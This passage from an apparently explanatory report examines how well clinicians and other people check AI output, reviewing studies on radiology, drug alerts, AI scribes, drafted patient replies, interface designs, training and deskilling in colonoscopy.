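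This result is compatible with the eye-tracking experiment. Suppose radiologists working unaided find 74 of 100 cancers. An AI then marks 90 of the 100, and the radiologists find 85% of those but only 39% of the 10 it misses. With the AI they find about 80 cancers in total, although they are worse than before at finding the ones it misses. MASAI measured the whole system, so it cannot show whether this happened. A hospital can therefore have good reason to adopt an AI even if its radiologists check the AI's output poorly, and can still save more lives by getting them to check it better.

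AI also helped doctors in a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, raising the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another study suggests that regular use may weaken doctors' unaided skills. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of benefit is strong for such narrow detection tasks, while the evidence of harm comes mostly from single studies or weaker designs.

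### Why doctors dismiss drug warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, but they often dismiss the warnings unread. This habit, called alert fatigue, develops when the warnings are usually wrong. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The software has changed since then, and a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because overriding a false alarm is correct.

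False alarms are common partly because dangerous prescriptions are rare. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. It produces 45 justified warnings and 995 false ones, so a doctor who dismisses every warning will be right 96% of the time.

Reading the warnings might still be worthwhile. At ten seconds each, the doctor would spend about four minutes for every dangerous prescription she found, which is little time to spend avoiding serious harm. But she may already know about the danger and have decided that the patient needs both drugs. If she learned something new from only one justified warning in ten, she would spend almost 40 minutes for each warning that was both justified and new to her.

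Software that gives fewer warnings can therefore prevent more harm. If doctors in this example read only 30% of the warnings and act correctly on those they read, they stop 13 or 14 of the 50 dangerous prescriptions. If the hospital adjusts the software so that it catches only 70% of dangerous prescriptions but raises false alarms on only 1% of safe ones, about a quarter of the warnings will be justified. If doctors then read 90% of the warnings, they will stop 31 or 32 dangerous prescriptions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hospital should judge an alert system by how many errors doctors prevent rather than how many the software detects.

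Doctors do sometimes follow automated advice that is wrong, however. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall. In another study it cites, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs. Timing may partly explain which advice doctors follow. A drug warning interrupts a doctor after she has decided what to prescribe, but she sees an automated heart reading before she has reached her own diagnosis.

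### Errors in notes that clinicians sign

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. The clinician was in the room, so she can often check the note from memory. Regulators rely on her doing this. In Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary.

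*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined how many errors a clinician would have to find when checking AI-written notes. Fox works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but the study did not test any of the researchers' own products. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note and flagged 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of these.

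Many of the errors would be easy to miss in a quick read. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold a vital drug. In another note, the same scribe halved a dose of paracetamol. Scribes also wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls, when no examination was possible. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed his mind, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

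The scribes had no access to patient records, which real systems often use to fill in names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The study also had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it does not show that AI notes are worse than the ones they replace.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had models review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under different standards. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, and the lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

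| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the standard. The choice of standard also affects any measure of how well clinicians check. The strict panel found an average of 1.2 errors per note, and the lenient reviewer found 8.9. If a clinician corrects one error per note, and both the panel and the reviewer counted that error, she catches about 83% of errors by the strict count and 11% by the lenient one.

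Clinicians' standards seem closer to the lenient one. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the strict panel had accepted, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 of the errors they saw that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't show whether nearly all the flagged errors were real or whether clinicians who are asked to check a flag tend to accept it. The second explanation would mean that the clinicians over-relied on the AI in a test meant to validate its judgement.

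Nobody has yet measured how many of these errors a clinician would catch before signing. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. One AI scribe repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud, and she would have to compare the note with her memory of the consultation to notice. In a companion study by the same team, other AI models that checked notes against transcripts detected added or altered content fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. They were poor at detecting missing content, scoring between 0.50 and 0.63.

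### Draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted messages. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors: one misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor addressed all four errors.

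Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for every draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have counted these drafts as checked. 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

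The study had no doctors writing replies from scratch, so it doesn't show how many would have recognised the blood clot or the diabetic emergency unaided. The misspelt drug name and the outdated vaccine advice are stronger evidence that the drafts did harm, because a doctor writing her own reply would not have had those mistakes in front of her. The doctors may have been less careful because nobody was going to receive the messages. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error, and if errors are rarer in practice, people may miss an even larger share of them.

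Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from software logs that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes an analysis of 146,000 messages at Dartmouth Health, which found that correcting a draft can take longer than writing the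 reply from scratch.

Clinicians may use few of the drafts and still miss errors. They may reject drafts for their tone or length and keep the ones that read well. They could accept a fluent reply that overlooks a blood clot, as most of the doctors in Biro's study did. To find out how often this happens, a hospital would have to compare the replies its clinicians sent with the patients' messages.

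## Which interface designs make people check more carefully?

The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients saw a finished answer before they had formed their own view. A designer could make them decide first, put evidence beside the draft, give them an AI tool to check it with, or send them only the drafts most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested versions of all four designs, mostly on volunteers doing short online tasks.

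### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing designs make users reason before they can accept an AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where clinicians use checklists, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to choose their own answer first and could then revise it, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

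These three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and reasons at once, but participants still followed wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right unaided. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, although they are probably not the people who most need the help.

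A trial published in September 2026 tested the decide-first design on professional judgement. It enrolled 240 student teachers at a Chinese university, some of whom worked without AI. The others chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations agreed with experts and half were misleading. One group recorded a judgement before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first.

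When the recommendation was misleading, those who decided first had 1.91 times the odds of matching the experts on both plan and reason (95% confidence interval: 1.41 to 2.59). They were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation in full. These results could arise because the first answer a person sees anchors their judgement. But deciding first also makes people consider each problem twice, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

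When the recommendation was good, the odds ratio was 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13). That could easily be chance, but it could also be a real loss, which would matter because most AI advice is good. If people who see the recommendation first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is good, the two odds ratios imply that people who decide first would be right 56% and 77% of the time. Deciding first would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of recommendations were misleading, compared with half in the trial.

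If people cling to their first answer, as Huang and colleagues warned accountants might, that would explain a loss when the advice is good. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their initial idea. The more certain drawback is the added time, since a doctor who works out her own diagnosis for every patient before opening the AI's does all of her old work and then reads the AI's diagnosis too.

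### Questions about the AI's plan

Deciding first is impractical for long documents, because users would have to write their own version before checking the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested shorter prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

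One group had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and the last only clicked "Proceed".

According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who got that question accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and significantly fewer than those who got the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either question was better than no question. The comparison may also understate how much a question can help, because everyone had to rate the output twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback on it, which alone would encourage people to check.

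A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, is hard to reconcile with the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback among people who got the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds among those with no prompt, which would mean that the question did harm. The most likely explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in this analysis, in which case the question helped. The results for the what-if question and for the tasks with planted errors are also the reverse of the raw results.

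Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two questions together as most helpful, although this combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions question, but one found it "more annoying than helpful". Another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

### Explanations and sources

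An explanation could help people catch errors by exposing faulty reasoning, but only if they work through the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept even wrong recommendations.

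Suppose a reviewer rejects 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If explanations make her more willing to accept any answer, she might reject 35% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Her ability to tell them apart ($d'$) would still be 0.84, because only her threshold for rejecting an answer would have changed.

Explanations are more useful when they make checking cheaper. Suppose an AI says that a 40-page lease lets the tenant leave on two months' notice. There is a 5% chance that this is wrong, an error would cost $200, and a check would find 90% of errors. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $200, or $9. If the AI explains only that it has considered all the termination provisions, the tenant still has to read the lease, which might take $50 worth of time. If it quotes the clause and gives its number, she can look it up for $1 worth. A sensible tenant would skip the first check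 and make the second. (She could still miss a later clause that overrides the quoted one.)

How an interface presents its sources also affects how much effort it takes to use them. *When Should I Trust This?* describes earlier experiments in which people often ignored links but engaged more with evidence they could open beside the answer. In its own interviews, participants preferred excerpts that showed exactly which part of a source supported a claim. An interface can also leave out the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence without the conclusion.

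### Confidence labels

*When Should I Trust This?* also tested "factuality indicators", which are labels meant to help readers judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no indicator, while others saw source labels, a statement that the AI's confidence was high or low, or both. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

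Participants shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. Average ratings were also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator carried no information, yet it affected ratings as much as the answer's actual correctness did, though both effects were small. The experiment measured only opinions about the answers, so it doesn't show whether any indicator made people check more or catch more errors.

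Interviews with eight people suggest that a confidence label could discourage checking. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Another would have used the label to decide how much research to do, which is sensible if the label is accurate. Participants also interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source.

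*When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### Arguments for and against each option

An AI can set out the case for and against several answers instead of defending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Participants decided which legal provision each post broke, such as the ban on hate speech or on inciting crime. One group got a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another got arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. The third had no AI. Everyone in the two AI groups saw one illegal post for which the AI was right and one for which it was wrong.

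| AI's help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The AI's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points among people who saw a single suggestion, compared with 8 points among those who saw both sides. The smaller drop is impressive because the wrong provision still came with the stronger supporting arguments. Seeing both sides helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, and less when it was irrelevant, since people were better at spotting those errors anyway.

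When the AI was right, people were 4.7 points less accurate with arguments on both sides than with single suggestions. This difference could be chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a meaningful loss. If the loss is real, showing both sides would improve average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, people would be right about 85% of the time with single suggestions and 82% with arguments on both sides. Showing both sides might still be better where following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

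Participants also had to explain why each post was illegal. Two trained annotators rated the explanations from people who had seen arguments on both sides no higher than those from the other groups. The design may have helped people choose between options without making them reason more deeply. Or the reporting form, where everyone was asked to mark the relevant legal elements and quote evidence, may already have prompted as much reasoning as people were willing to do.

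### AI that helps with the checking

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help on 3,957 questions, including many that people overseeing AI might face, such as whether a planned action is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and generally used the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the third condition, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the participant. The table compares participants' accuracy on questions that the model got right or wrong when it answered them separately. The figures in the "model right" column are approximate.

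| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

The overall figures are close because two large differences nearly cancel out. Of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 653 right and 347 wrong. People working alone got 127 of those 347 right, while people with Sonnet's help got only about 71, which is 56 fewer. But people with Sonnet's help got 48 more of the other 653 right.

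But an organisation that already has the model's answers benefits only when people correct the wrong ones, and people who had help did this much less often. Judged by overall accuracy alone, Sonnet's help would appear almost harmless and Gemini's slightly useful.

Offering alternatives did little to stop people from choosing wrong answers. In a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. There were at most three candidates, so choosing at random would have done better. People could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its wrong answers more convincing.

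The other design was meant to leave the difficult parts to people. But in a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it answered all of them, so participants were mostly reviewing its answers.

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate online studies. Their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or motivation. Only 11 people answered the questions about dangerous plans unaided. The similar drop with both kinds of help is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both comparisons use the same unaided answers. The assistants also lacked web search on two sets of questions where the models in the comparison had it, so people may have seen worse advice than the table indicates.

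These results may be compatible with the finding by Sekwenz and colleagues that showing several options helped when the AI was wrong. That study compared several options with a single suggestion, while Shi and colleagues compared them with no help at all. Several options could well be better than one suggestion and still leave people worse at catching the AI's errors than they would be with no help.

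### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If people review confident AI answers badly, it might be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach, called selective automation, in their second fact-checking experiment. In the best version, GPT-4o alone classified the statements it was confident about, and people judged only those it gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true.

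The researchers compared five arrangements on 2,000 people. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide after seeing one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
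| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Leaving every statement to the AI would have given 73.3% accuracy, so people improved on the AI, but only on the statements where it was unsure. Seeing the AI's estimate for those statements made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% provides little information. When people judged every statement, showing the estimate as one of three broad levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage, so a simple traffic-light display may be enough if it is accurate.

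Selective automation did not make people check more carefully. The AI left them about 45% of the statements, and they spent roughly 44 seconds on each, about as long as before. Results improved because people could no longer overrule the AI when it was probably right.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol alone would judge 86.4% of statements correctly. If people saw its estimates and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If they were sent only the uncertain 13.9% of statements, accuracy would be 86.7%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

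The drawback of this design is that nobody checks the confident mistakes. On these estimates, about 10% of the verdicts that Sol issued without review would disagree with the answer key. However, when the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same proportion holds for the automated verdicts, about 4% would really be wrong. That may be acceptable for trivia but not for drug doses. The design also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas a hospital would want much stronger evidence before automatically ruling out a blood clot than before ordering another scan.

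Having people check only the cases where the AI is unsure also requires confidence scores that match how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's scores using thousands of statements with known answers. A hospital would need similar data from its own patients and would have to keep collecting it as patients and software changed. If it stopped checking the confident cases, it could fail to notice the AI making more errors in them.

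Shi and colleagues' results suggest that sorting cases this way is difficult across varied tasks. People and Sonnet made different mistakes, so a sorter that always picked whichever was right would have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they used hindsight to pick the best sorting rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone.

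A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to whether it is right. When one correct and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the correct one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time. For Gemini the figure is 68%, and chance would give 50%. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend using answers where the model is confident and wrong to test designs such as having people decide first, because sorting by confidence would keep people from seeing many of those answers.

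## Can training make clinicians better at checking AI?

A doctor can apply her training to every tool she uses, while an interface helps only the people who use it. But hospitals use "training" to mean several different things, and each should change something different about how she checks AI output.

An AI literacy course explains how AI systems work and where they fail, so a doctor who takes one should expect more errors and check more often. Practice on cases where the AI is wrong should teach her the same lesson through experience, and may also show her what the errors look like. Feedback on the AI errors she missed should make her less confident that she catches them all, which gives her a reason to slow down. Regular practice without AI should preserve the medical skill she needs to recognise a wrong answer.

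Training can also make doctors more suspicious of all AI advice without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A fair test of training therefore needs to include both kinds and score doctors separately on each.

### AI literacy courses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong recommendations lowered doctors' scores even though all of them had taken a 20-hour AI course. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. Suppose these doctors lost 23 points in the affected cases. The course prevented almost half of the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 40 points, and none of it if they would also have lost 23. A trial of the course's effect should assign doctors to it at random, since those who volunteer for 20 hours of training may already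 be unusually careful.

Professional bodies recommend such courses anyway. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which represents doctors who examine the gut with a camera, published a curriculum in December 2025. It calls for teaching the basics of AI, hands-on practice with approved systems and awareness of automation bias. At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each of its six statements. In the published paper, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues explain that the statements are expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally. They also write that no study had tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy "and beyond". That claim is too broad, because psychologists had tested such training on people who supervise simulated industrial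 plants.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, partly because students who start near the top have little room to improve. The exercise had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the lecture made any difference.

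Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than the others did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. But the rating measured only how much the AI influenced students, so a student who abandoned the right diagnosis because of the chatbot was correct to rate it as influential. The 26 students whose accuracy fell are better evidence of a problem, because they had recently heard a lecture on AI's limitations and still replaced a better ranking with a worse one. Their number doesn't show whether the lecture helped, since it might have been higher or the same without the lecture.

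### Practice on cases where the AI is wrong

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing a lecture with experience. In it, 24 people ran a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail, which is roughly what an AI literacy course tells doctors.

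Participants who had experienced missed faults were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and made about as many commission errors as those who had only heard a warning. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who experience a missed alarm learn to look when the aid is silent but get no reason to doubt its diagnoses. Similarly, a radiologist who practises on cancers that an AI failed to mark might learn to search the unmarked parts of an image and still accept a wrong "benign" label on a marked lump.

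Practice on wrong diagnoses seems to help people check diagnoses, though not enough. In a related experiment from the same Berlin laboratory, published in 2008, people who had met rare failures of the aid during training were less complacent, but some still followed wrong recommendations. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey later co-wrote, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. His laboratory's results suggest that training can still reduce parts of the problem without eliminating it.

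Seeing an AI fail a few times in training may have a large effect on clinicians. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected them more strongly than good experiences did. This could help a hospital with little time for training. But a course that included only wrong AI advice might well produce the algorithm aversion that Mori and colleagues warn of, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake go on to ignore it when it is right.

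Clinical versions of this training are mainly proposals. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggest giving students an AI's list of possible diagnoses and having them find the ones that sound plausible but don't fit how the body works. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests simulations with deliberately wrong advice for doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also recommends that doctors pause to think whenever the AI conflicts with their bedside findings. Neither paper tests whether doctors then catch more errors in their own work.

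With simulated cases, a doctor can find out immediately what she missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a doctor notices half of its mistakes. She sees it fail once in 100 cases, so it seems to her to make half as many mistakes as it does. Programmers did fix more silent defects in AI-written code after seeing their first-round results, but all of them saw their results, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

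### A warning light beside the recommendation

Another approach is to remind doctors to be careful at the moment they need to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested this on 72 doctors who had each already completed at least ten hours of training in using LLMs. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

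A randomly chosen group of the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and as a red, amber or green traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families. Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

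Doctors who saw the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. In the earlier trial, errors in three of six cases lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have offset roughly half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different LLMs and different doctors, and the true gain could be much smaller than 7.6 points.

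The doctors saw both cues, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a good benchmark score would, if anything, have encouraged doctors to trust the recommendations too much, and half of them contained serious errors.

It is less clear whether the light made doctors analyze cases more. A red light could prompt a doctor to reread the case and work out her own diagnosis. She could also just follow the light, rejecting whatever is red and accepting whatever is green. Either response would raise scores as long as the light was usually right, so we can't tell from a higher average score which one occurred.

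The way to find out is to make the light wrong. Suppose doctors without a light catch 40% of wrong recommendations. With one, they catch 70% of those it marks red, but only 20% of those it marks green, because green reassures them. If the light marks a share $s$ of the wrong recommendations red, their overall catch rate is

$$0.7s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.5s$$

A light that flags 90% of errors would raise the catch rate to 65%, and one that flags 30% would lower it to 35%. The light would do harm if it flagged fewer than 40% of errors. Researchers could show green lights beside some wrong recommendations and see whether doctors with the light did worse on those than doctors without it.

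The light may also be less accurate in a hospital than in the trial. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, and other LLMs can probably detect an inserted error that they wouldn't have made. They may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's natural errors, because models trained on similar text can be prone to the same errors.

If the light proves accurate, a simpler option is to withhold recommendations that get a red light, so doctors would diagnose those cases without seeing a wrong answer. This might work better than showing them the wrong answer with a warning, and the next trial could easily test it in a third group. Neither approach is training in the usual sense, because a doctor who moves to a hospital without the light may be no better at checking than before.

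### Does working with AI weaken unaided skill?

Courses and warning lights are of limited use if doctors lose the skill to recognise a wrong answer. In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin (2025) distinguishes deskilling (losing a skill) from never-skilling (failing to develop it) and mis-skilling (picking up the AI's errors and biases).

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

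Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

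This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take other patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits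 instead.

The results with AI also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling makes AI look better than it is in randomized trials, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. But a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, which is what happened. (The drop with AI could also be chance.)

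The additional adenomas that doctors missed may not have been the most dangerous ones, since doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian figures in the table aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

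| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved, but most of the gain disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who started with the lowest detection rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning the procedure, and ordinary progress over many months could have hidden some loss of skill.

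The trial doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors either. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland. These doctors also got no detectable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths, they might have searched less actively on days when it was off. That habit could fade once doctors stop using AI permanently. A loss of skill should last longer, although the Norwegians might have recovered through practice before the trial had enough cases to detect the loss.

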